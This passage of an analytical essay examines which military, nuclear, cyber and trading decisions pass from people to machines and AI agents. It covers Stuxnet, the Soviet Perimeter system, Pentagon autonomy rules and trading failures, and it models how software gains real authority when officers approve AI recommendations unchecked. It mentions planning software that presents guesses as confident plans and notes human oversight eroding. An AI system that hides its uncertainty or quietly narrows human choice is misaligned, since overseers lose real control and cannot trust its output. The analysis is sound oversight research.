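Losing contact has the same effect as running out of time, because a weapon cannot use an answer that never arrives, however long it could wait. Stuxnet, the computer code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is an early example from cyber operations. Security researchers exposed it in 2010, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the makers could not count on sending the code orders once it was inside. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the makers had therefore built everything the sabotage needed into the code itself.

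People had chosen the purpose, the target and the plan. The code checked whether it had reached the right equipment and, if it had, moved from spreading to doing damage without human approval. The code therefore made the commitment decision in an operation against another state's nuclear programme. Its makers had also decided part of the ending in advance by setting a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading. It reached roughly 100,000 computers, nearly all of them outside its target, and left alone the equipment that did not match.

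Stuxnet followed a fixed routine, so it was not an agent. An agent in the same position could change the plan if the plant differed from what the agent's makers expected. Once out of contact with them, it would therefore make more decisions itself than Stuxnet did in 2010.

Weapons designers face the same problem when an opponent jams a weapon's radio link. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target, could keep pursuing a target chosen by an operator after losing the connection. Ukrainian forces use similar terminal guidance. This software takes over only the last part of an attack. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have done more in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call the drone fully autonomous, a description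 its manufacturer rejects.

Attackers can choose not to delegate even if they expect to lose the link to their machine. Designers can make a drone abandon its attack when the link drops, and planners of an intrusion can rule out sealed networks. They delegate if they would rather let the machine continue than lose the opportunity. A ship's captain under attack has less choice, because doing nothing may mean losing the ship. Time pressure to delegate is therefore strongest in defence, and in attacks it depends much more on how badly people want the result.

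### The gravest decision with the shortest deadline

Under the bottom-up view, the decision to use nuclear weapons should be among the last that a leader gives up. But a missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take half that time or less. After officers detect the launch and check the warning, a president might have ten minutes or less to respond. An attack could also kill the president or cut off communications.

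President Eisenhower dealt with this by delegating the decision to people in advance. In 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence without a separate presidential decision, and in 1957 he approved a broader authorisation. Instructions completed in 1959 let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons after an attack if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The documents, later published by the National Security Archive, show that Eisenhower worried about misuse by lower-ranking officers. The first authorisation covered air defence, where the deadline was shortest, which fits the view that decisions with the shortest deadlines are delegated first.

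Britain instead prepares for lost contact by having each prime minister write letters to the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines, who would open them only if an attack had destroyed the government. The prime minister either decides in advance what the commander should do or leaves the choice to the commander.

Soviet engineers automated part of the decision to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. Their system, Perimeter, became operational in 1985, and David Hoffman reconstructs how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders could activate it in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it still had contact with the high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit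 launch orders to the missiles below.

The Soviet leadership considered a version of Perimeter with no people in the bunker and rejected it. In the system they built, machines handled most of the assessment and helped determine who held authority, but a person still had to decide to launch. Supporters had reason to think the system made war less likely, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate would have less need to launch at the first warning and could wait to see whether the warning was real.

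Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in a 2019 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were reducing the president's decision time towards zero. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the nuclear forces, using responses settled beforehand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was keen to use AI almost everywhere else, said he would hesitate to use it in nuclear command.

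Critics doubted that a machine could reliably recognise a nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. He reasoned partly that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, which the warning system could not take into account. James Johnson, writing for CSIS, adds that there is almost no real data on nuclear war for training an AI system, so its designers would have to rely on simulations of how an opponent behaves.

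Governments also have some control over how short the deadline is. American submarines at sea should survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later, so the president needs to decide within minutes mainly to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed or to act before communications fail. Governments that want more time can make their forces and communications harder to destroy instead of giving the decision to a computer.

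### What the rules allow

American policy explicitly allows for short deadlines. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles.

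The 2023 text extends the exemption beyond its original reason. It also covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment, without mentioning time-critical attacks. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on developing such weapons. The directive is stricter about lost contact. A weapon that cannot complete its engagement within the time and area its operator intended must stop or get further instructions before it continues.

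The Pentagon may soon change the rules in this directive. It first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, which meant by 3 September. It also requires a review every year. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published on 23 September, still treated the 2023 text as current.

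Wood and Hamilton also describe a deadline for reviewers. Armed forces want to retrain their AI models on fresh battlefield data, but testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close a gap in the rules by treating the whole AI-enabled chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Otherwise a commander could leave the decision to fire to a person while software rushed through every decision before it.

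Suppliers have also tried to set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A framework accompanying Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 had already barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from the steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which removed the rule. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. Congress had separately made it US policy, in the defence act for fiscal year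 2025, to require positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and the repeal left that policy in place.

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a narrower promise from the same interview, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's account called more generally for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the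 agreement Bessent described, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

The difference between Bessent's two versions matters for air defence. A ship in Auto-Special does not obviously break a rule about major actions, since shooting down one missile is a small act of self-defence. It might break a rule requiring a person to take part in every decision, unless turning on the mode counts as taking part. Governments could also disagree about which actions are major, because an automatic system that shoots down an airliner can start a crisis between them.

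### Deciding before the operation starts

If people can't deliberate during an engagement, they could do it earlier. *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a commentary by Burak Oktenli for the British defence institute RUSI, makes this case by comparing two American operations against Iran. In one of these, Midnight Hammer, in June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz. Planners had chosen the targets, the type of bomb and the number to drop beforehand, some of it over years of weapons testing, so the pilots did not make these choices. Oktenli accepts that this was a scripted strike and not pre-delegation in the strict sense, which gives a commander on the spot discretion within set rules. In both cases, people exercise their judgment before the operation instead of during it.

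The second operation, Epic Fury, began in late February 2026 and used AI to find and process targets at great speed. On its first day an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data were about nine years old, from when the building belonged to a military compound. Oktenli blames the shortened process, which no longer forced anyone to check whether the data were still accurate. He concludes that NATO should require a step before an attack in which others can inspect who authorised it and on what information. Allies would need this step to use their "red card", the right to refuse a strike that breaks their national rules.

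At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics similarly warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Johnson cites research that people defer to machines more when they are rushed and under stress, which would make a check in the last few seconds less useful than one the day before.

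But the comparison cannot fully support this argument. Midnight Hammer had a few fixed targets that analysts had watched for years, while Epic Fury had more than 1,000 in its first 24 hours. Oktenli concedes that this explains part of the difference, but replies that the problem at Minab was that nobody was required to check the data, not that the target was hard to find. That is a fair reply about Minab, but it leaves open whether the checks used for a handful of bunkers could work for a thousand buildings, or whether a force that insisted on them would attack fewer targets.

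The Minab case also shows a risk of making decisions in advance, which is that they can stand for years without enough scrutiny. Someone had classified that building years earlier, presumably without any rush, and the classification then went out of date. Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile were also set in advance, and a Tornado met them. Standing American instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him missing, even if the attack was conventional or came from only one of the two. President Johnson's advisers noticed this in 1968 and had the instructions changed.

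Settling authority early therefore protects deliberation only if someone checks the decision again close to the moment of use, and that check takes some of the time that was already short. The more people decide in advance, the more they also rely on an AI agent to recognise when their conditions apply. People still set the limits and choose the target categories, but the agent decides whether to attack in each case. That may still be the best arrangement available for a ship facing eight missiles, but it is a poor reason to hurry an attack on a building that will still be there the next day.

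### The order this view predicts

The order varies between operations because the same decision can take seconds in one and months in another. For a force under attack or out of contact, the order is roughly as follows.

| Order | Decision | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execution | Seconds or less |
| 2 | Target choice, among threats already on their way | Seconds |
| 3 | Commitment, in defence or retaliation | Seconds to minutes, or no contact at all |
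| 4 | Assessment, when it determines whether to fire again | Seconds to minutes |
| 5 | Plan | Minutes to days, but shorter if the first plan fails out of contact |
| 6 | Ending | Usually days or longer |
| 7 | Limits | Set before the operation |
| 8 | Purpose | Set before the operation |

Commitment moves up to third, from fifth in the order based on command doctrine, and can be handed over this early even when the consequences are as grave as nuclear war. Ending could also move up if two automatic systems began reacting to each other, as trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash, because people might not be able to step in before the damage was done.

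On this view, agents in cyber operations would first get authority to defend networks against fast attacks and to carry out intrusions where their operators can't reach them. Spies who have a working connection and can wait months inside a network would still decide whether to go further. In influence campaigns, agents would be allowed to respond to breaking news before they were allowed to choose the audience for a year-long campaign. When people have a working connection and time to decide, deadlines give them no reason to hand over even the most routine decisions.

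## The view that measurable and limited decisions go first: algorithmic trading

Many pension funds handed their share purchases to trading programs even though they were under little time pressure. A fund that wants to buy 30,000 shares of IBM usually has all day to do it. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007) estimate that trading programs accounted for close to zero US trading volume in the late 1990s and about a third by 2007. This history suggests that people hand over a decision once they can measure how well it turned out and limit the damage from a mistake.

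### What passed from traders to machines

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated its record-keeping before it automated any decisions. Its members welcomed automatic reporting of completed trades in 1966, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. In 1976 the exchange opened DOT, a system that sent small orders to the trading floor electronically. The trade itself was still made by a specialist, a member of the exchange who ran the market in particular stocks, matching buyers with sellers and sometimes trading with them.

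An upgrade, SuperDOT, followed in 1984. Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee (1993) calculated in *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* that by 1992 it carried about 75% of the orders that reached specialists but only 28% of the shares traded. Floor brokers still handled large orders by hand because they had to release them to the market bit by bit. Computers almost never completed a trade without a person. The economist Larry Harris said that specialists "still had to basically press the button".

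This was partly a choice. Bill Lupien, who suggested the 1978 link between the NYSE and the regional exchanges, said that automatic execution would have been possible but the NYSE did not want it. The exchange belonged to the specialists and brokers whose work a machine would have replaced. Its chairman defended the arrangement in 1980 as respect for human judgment. People may therefore keep a decision for themselves because they earn a living from it, a motive missing from all four predictions.

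From the late 1990s, programs took over the job of splitting large orders into small ones. A floor broker used to stand at the post where IBM shares were traded and buy a little at a time to avoid pushing up the price. Once trading became electronic, a program could do the same more cheaply, and by 2007 nearly every large broker offered its clients a set of these programs. They are called execution algorithms, and they carry out orders that a person has already decided on.

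Programs took over quoting prices a few years later. Until 2003, specialists and their clerks published the best available buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then automated that step, so outside programs could see each change at once and post or withdraw their own quotes in response. A quote commits whoever posts it to trade at that price, so programs were now making small commitments all day. By some estimates, high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, made up as much as 75% of US volume in 2009.

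In the usual account, the last tasks programs took on were finding signals, such as a price that is out of line with related prices, and building whole portfolios. People kept control of the mandate (what a fund is for and what it may buy), the capital and the limits on losses, which correspond to the purpose and limits of a military, cyber or influence operation. The NYSE also kept some people on its floor, and in 2017, when all its markets ran electronically, it still advertised their "human judgment and accountability".

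### A less tidy order in practice

Some investors automated higher-level choices, such as which shares to buy, early on. In 1976, the same year as DOT, Vanguard opened the first index fund for ordinary savers. It bought shares in the companies on a published list. In the mid-1980s, a group at Morgan Stanley used computers to find pairs of shares whose prices had drifted apart. By 1987, many pension funds used portfolio insurance, a formula that set how much of their money to keep in shares, although people still placed most of the resulting trades.

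Currency trading fits the usual account even less well. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) studied EBS, an electronic market for banks that began admitting trading programs in 2003. By the end of 2007, computers took part in almost 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading. Execution algorithms were less common there than in share trading, and one of the first strategies that traders automated was triangular arbitrage, which is a search for signals.

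Suppose one euro costs $1.30 and one dollar costs 110 yen. A euro should then cost 143 yen. If someone offers 143.10 yen for a euro, a trader can buy euros with dollars, sell them for yen, change the yen back into dollars and make a profit of about 0.07%. A program can spot that price difference and trade on it in less than a second.

But people were still better at judging what a currency was worth. Chaboud and colleagues (2012) found, in an earlier draft of the same study, that trades started by people explained more of the movement in exchange rates than trades started by computers did.

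The signals that traders automated early gave quick, clear results. Traders know within seconds whether a triangular trade made money, while someone who bets on a change in Japanese interest rates may wait months and never be sure why the bet paid off. So the speed and clarity of the result seem to predict what traders automated better than any ranking of decisions from execution up to strategy.

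### An order for a million shares

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell a million shares that trade at about $50 each. Selling them all at once would drive the price down. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* describes the usual solution, using the example of a program that sells Coca-Cola shares at 5% of each hour's trading volume. If a million shares change hands in an hour, it sells no more than 50,000 of them. Our fund manager chooses 10% and a program that adjusts every minute:

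q = 0.10 × V

Here V is the total number of shares traded in the last minute, and q is the number the program tries to sell in the next minute. If 20 million shares trade evenly over a session of six and a half hours, V is about 51,000. The program then sells about 5,100 shares a minute and finishes in a little over three hours.

| The fund manager decides | The program decides |
|---|---|
| Whether to sell this company at all | How many shares to offer each minute |
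| The total of one million shares | When in that minute to send each order |
| The pace, at 10% of volume | Which exchange to send it to |
| The lowest acceptable price, say $48 | Whether to wait for a buyer or take the best price on offer |
| When to call off the sale | When to withdraw an unsold order and try another price |

Afterwards the manager can compare the result with the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of every share traded in those three hours:

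VWAP = Σ(p × v) / Σv

where p is the price of each trade and v is the number of shares in it. If this average was $49.90 and the program got $49.88, it fell short by $20,000 on a sale of almost $50 million. A single badly timed order, say 500 shares at five cents too little, costs $25. And because of the price floor, the program cannot sell the shares for less than $48 million in total, however badly it performs.

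### Why execution went first

The program in this example makes hundreds of decisions before lunch, and the manager learns the result of each one almost immediately. That makes skill easy to separate from luck. As a rough rule, the number of independent results needed is

n ≈ (2σ / μ)²

where μ is the average gain from using the program and σ is how much the result typically varies. If a program saves one cent a share on average and individual results vary by about ten cents, 400 orders are enough, which is a few hours' work. A stock-picker who beats the market by five percentage points a year on average, with results that vary by 20 points, would need 64 years to prove it. Clients can test an execution algorithm but have to take a stock-picker largely on trust.

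The client and the broker also judge the sale by the same measure, the average price, which both can calculate from public records. Neither has to rely on the other's account of how the sale went. If the client doesn't like what is happening, they can cancel the unsold part of the order and buy back shares they have just sold, usually at a small loss. Economists have formal models of delegation under limits like the manager's price floor.

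Growth in trading volume is a rival explanation, but it explains only why exchanges and brokers wanted machines, not why clients trusted a program to split an order years before most of them trusted one to choose the shares. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, an overview of algorithmic trading, reports that the volume of trading in the companies of the Dow Jones index doubled every 7.5 years between 1929 and 2009, but every 2.9 years in the last decade of that period. People could not have handled that many orders by hand, though programs also created some of the extra volume by splitting large orders into small ones.

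### Whether the programs traded well

Hendershott and colleagues studied 943 companies on the NYSE from February 2001 to December 2005. They could not see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages. For the largest companies, the count rose from about 35 a minute per stock to about 250. Trading also became cheaper over those years, but possibly for other reasons.

The NYSE's switch to automatic quotes in 2003 helped researchers isolate the effects of algorithmic trading. The exchange switched different stocks on different dates, so researchers could compare stocks that had switched with those that had not. Message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about half. In the largest stocks, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by about half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), from an average of a little over five. There was no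 reliable effect in smaller companies. The published version of the study, by Hendershott and colleagues (2011), relies on the same switch.

The gain came in the most heavily traded stocks, where programs got the most feedback. Traders and investors did not get all of it, because those who supplied quotes also earned more per trade. The researchers suspect that the few firms with good programs faced little competition at first.

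Chaboud and colleagues had better data, since EBS recorded whether a person or a computer had entered each order. Triangular gaps worth at least one basis point were open about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time by 2007. Statistical tests showed that computer trading caused part of this fall, and that the gaps also led to more computer trading. In the published version (2014), Chaboud and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to computers that accepted prices already on offer.

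The programs also seem to have behaved alike. They traded with one another much less often than they would have if people and programs had been matched at random, which suggests that many of them were trying to buy or sell the same thing at the same moment. On 16 August 2007, programs as a group sold dollars heavily as the yen rose sharply, while people's orders were far more evenly split. Over the whole period this similarity did no measurable damage to the market, but a cap on each program's losses does not limit the combined effect when they all do the same thing.

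### Three failures and the decisions behind them

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by almost 23%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Portfolio insurance, a formula for selling stock index futures as prices fall, contributed to it, though economists disagree about how much, since markets abroad also crashed. Funds used futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price later, because they were cheaper to trade than hundreds of individual shares. The strategy protects one fund if somebody else is willing to buy. By 1987 so many funds used it that portfolio insurers tried to sell about $4 billion of futures in a single day as buyers disappeared. The strategy failed because it did not account for other funds selling in the same way. Execution was not at fault, since people in the Chicago trading pits still handled most of those orders by shouting them.

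The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began with an order much like the one for a million shares. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

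Higher volume that day did not necessarily make a large order easier to absorb, as Benefits Canada reported, although traders usually treat high volume as a sign that the market can absorb one. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and other short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. The Dow dropped by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion in value briefly vanished, according to CNNMoney (2010).

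The program had followed its instructions, but its limits were at fault because the person who set up the sale had left out a minimum price. CME, which ran the futures market, defended the order as legitimate and pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. That figure is a fair measure of the order's size, but a poor guide to its effect while buyers were leaving.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its router received customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the servers, and an old function there no longer counted how much of each parent order was complete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), which regulates American stock markets, said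 the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

The router failed at assessment because it could not detect that its work was done. People then failed to end the operation. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. When trading went wrong, engineers removed the new software from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. By the time Knight stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. The loss averaged only about $115 per order sent, but small losses per action give little protection if nothing limits the number of actions.

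### The controls that followed, and the few reversals

After the 1987 crash, the NYSE took back some of what it had delegated. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reported that month that the exchange had asked its members to stop using SuperDOT for index arbitrage until further notice. Index arbitrage exploits gaps between the prices of futures and shares. The exchange later adopted a narrower restriction, Rule 80A. One part of the rule, described in an SEC document, held back orders from computerised basket trading for five minutes if S&P 500 futures fell by 12 points. Another part, the "collar", restricted index arbitrage on days when the Dow moved by 50 points.

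As share prices rose, 50 points became an ordinary day's movement, so the exchange loosened the collar. It switched to a 2% trigger in February 1999, according to *NYSE Rule 80A* (2007), a notice from the Chicago options exchange CBOE. In 2007 the NYSE asked the SEC to let it abolish the collar. Finextra's *NYSE drops curbs on program trading* reports that the collar had applied 17 times that year and that the exchange believed it neither restrained nor increased volatility. The most direct attempt to slow automated trading lasted almost two decades and covered a narrow set of trades.

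Circuit breakers, which halt trading in the whole market after a large fall, have lasted longer. American exchanges have had them since 1988. The Flash Crash ended soon after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. No person could have made that decision as quickly. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon.

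The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers instead. They must have controls that block mistaken and duplicate orders, and any orders that would exceed preset credit and capital limits, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, but Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in, and it had not connected the account accumulating unwanted shares to its overall limits. Knight paid $12 million, the first penalty the SEC imposed under the rule.

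Many firms and exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. A person can trigger the switch, or software can do so when losses reach a set amount.

After 2010, regulators and firms tightened the limits and automated part of the decision to stop trading, but they did not return the slicing of orders to floor brokers. With American air strikes, by contrast, successive presidents moved the same approvals up and down the chain of command. One likely reason for the difference is that the cost of slower trading was measurable, and brokers had by then lost many of the people who used to do the work.

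### Language-model agents

Most execution algorithms follow a fixed rule, so they are not agents. Language-model agents can read the news, pick shares and decide how much of each to hold, so they also cover finding signals and building portfolios. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language models on live prices and news. The models did use this information, but those at the top of a popular general ranking were not the best traders. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but by the rule of thumb above, a few weeks of returns are still very weak evidence of a trader's skill.

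The models also differed in how much risk they took. *When Agents Trade* (2025) likewise found that, of four kinds of agent trading shares and cryptocurrencies in live markets, some were aggressive and others cautious. An agent's design made more difference than its language model. Two of the designs had different risk styles from the start.

A client who tells a portfolio-building agent to "grow this money" may have formal control over risk but leave much of the real control to whoever built the agent. The million-share order avoids this problem because the manager sets the pace and the minimum price as numbers. An agent that builds a portfolio needs similar limits, such as a maximum loss, a maximum holding in one company and a ban on borrowing. If people can write down these limits and software outside the agent enforces them, they have less need to understand how the agent picks shares.

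### Where markets differ from war and espionage

Both sides of a trade see the same price, but results in war and espionage are often disputed. A camera may show that a bomb hit a building but not who was inside, and an intruder may copy a million files without learning whether any of them matter. Easy measures can also mislead. An influence campaign can count views and replies within minutes, but its purpose is to change what people believe or do. An agent that tries to maximize replies could succeed by annoying people who already disagree with it, much as the trading program in 2010 followed its volume target exactly.

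The formula for separating skill from luck also applies to military, cyber and influence operations. A campaign that sends thousands of messages produces many results, and a navy can fire at test targets repeatedly. Decisions to start a war are too rare to show whether an agent is good at making them.

Markets also have institutions that contain damage. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller, collects deposits from both and completes the trade if one of them goes bankrupt. Exchanges can cancel trades, but after Knight's error they did so in only six stocks, and outside investors had to rescue the company within days. Still, nobody died and the exchanges opened the next morning, whereas no authority could undo the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 or the strike on the school in Minab.

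Traders also deceive one another, so deception separates markets from military, cyber and influence operations less than it seems to. Some place large orders that they mean to cancel, so that others will misread demand. Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, did this on the day of the Flash Crash and later pleaded guilty in an American court. But the exchange had a record of every order and a court could punish him, whereas an intelligence service that feeds false data to an enemy's AI agent is doing its job.

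Losses are also harder to limit than in trading. A commander can restrict how many drones an agent may launch, over what area and for how long, much like the manager's limit of a million shares. But those restrictions don't limit the damage from a single mistake if a drone might hit a hospital or a head of state. In espionage, one careless action can alert the victim, who may then find every other machine the intruder has entered. Dividing an operation into small steps therefore doesn't ensure that a mistake in one step causes only a small loss.

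The analogy with algorithmic trading works best for operations that already resemble a business. Criminals who extort money can easily measure success, since each victim either pays or doesn't, and they can compare results across hundreds of victims. They also care less about harm to others, so damage that would make a government stop may not count as a loss to them. Caps restrain an operation only if the people who set them count the harm it does to others.

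### The order this view predicts

Applied to military, cyber and influence operations, the view predicts roughly this order:

| Order | Decision | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execution | It produces many quick results, and each action is usually small |
| 2 | Assessment, when the result is something to count | People need an agreed score before they can trust a machine with much else |
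| 3 | Target choice, among many similar and cheap targets | One wrong choice costs little, and the next result comes soon |
| 4 | Plan, within a fixed budget | Planners can cap the total cost, but they need longer to see whether a plan was good |
| 5 | Commitment, when people can reverse the step | A cap means little once the damage is permanent |
| 6 | Ending, apart from automatic stops | The terms depend on what the result is worth |
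| 7 | Limits | Every other cap depends on them |
| 8 | Purpose | Nobody can score it without first deciding what to value |

On this view, people hand over the decision to end an operation late, except for automatic stops. In trading, a kill switch with a numerical trigger is easy to test and does little harm if it fires by mistake, so people could give it to software at the same time as execution. Stopping an air attack or a cyber intrusion halfway may itself be dangerous, so the trigger would need more thought.

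The order also depends on the operation. Choosing which of 10,000 social media accounts to answer and choosing one building to bomb are both choices of target, but the first could go to an agent very early while the second would stay with people. This view differs most from the view based on deadlines when the decision is one of commitment, such as whether to fire. A ship's crew might let a machine fire because only seconds are left, but on this view the short deadline is a reason to delegate only if the crew can also limit what a wrong shot would do.

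## The view that advice takes over before authority does

Software can gain control of a decision without anyone choosing to hand it over. Suppose an AI system compares 300 ways to respond to a missile attack and shows a president three of them. The president picks one and signs the order, and so keeps formal authority over the decision, but the software has already ruled out the other 297 options. On this view, software may shape some of the gravest decisions while people still have to sign for minor ones.

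Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that military power increasingly comes from structuring choices, which AI does by filtering information, ordering options and speeding up commitment. Annett therefore wants people to influence a decision throughout, rather than only approve it at one point. This is an opinion piece and has no data on how often software has such power. Economists had already worked out how a subordinate can gain this power over decisions.

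### Why a superior approves without checking

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who proposes one. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who knows picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate knows, the superior accepts the proposal, because picking a project blindly could turn out much worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

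(1 − E)e

The superior in this model is neither lazy nor biased, and may do well out of approving things unchecked. Let B be the value of the superior's favourite project, and α the share of that value the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of checking, the superior can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, that comes to 78% of B if their aims are close (α = 0.8), but 42% if they are far apart (α = 0.3). Losing real authority to an AI system is therefore much more dangerous if its aims differ from the commander's.

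In the model, superiors check more when more is at stake and less when they trust the subordinate. They also check less when they have many subordinates or little time. Planning software can add to both pressures. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour during DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment in 2025. Suppose an officer has an hour to review recommendations and needs ten minutes to check each one properly. Suppose also that the software finds the best answer nine times out of ten, so e is 0.9, and that E is the share of recommendations the officer has time to check.

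| Recommendations in the hour | Time available for each | E | Chance that the software has real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 0% |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 0.3 | 63% |
| 60 | 1 minute | 0.1 | 81% |
| 300 | 12 seconds | 0.02 | 88% |
| 6,000 | 0.6 seconds | 0.001 | 90% |

Each problem needs only one solution, so the officer doesn't have to read all 6,000. But even 20 recommendations are too many to check, and something has to cut the 300 solutions for each problem down to one. If software ranks them, it has made most of the choice before the officer starts reading.

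AI systems differ from the subordinates in the model in two ways that make unchecked approval riskier. Human subordinates work harder when their superior overrules them less, so Aghion and Tirole find that a somewhat overloaded superior can be good for an organisation. Software presumably doesn't need this encouragement. Subordinates in the model also admit when they know nothing, whereas planning software may produce a plan anyway. In the last row of the table, about one plan in ten would then be a guess that looks like the other plans.

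Unworkable AI plans may be getting rarer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans of attack in about eight seconds while staff took 16 minutes to write three, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In the next experiment, DASH-3, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, according to Nellis Air Force Base, while staff took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best software against typical human performance, and Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Still, staff whose own plans fail about half the time have good reason to follow software whose plans fail 3% of the time, and they would get little practice at spotting those failures.

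### How often people follow a machine

People sometimes follow a machine's advice even when they could have seen it was wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They also sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

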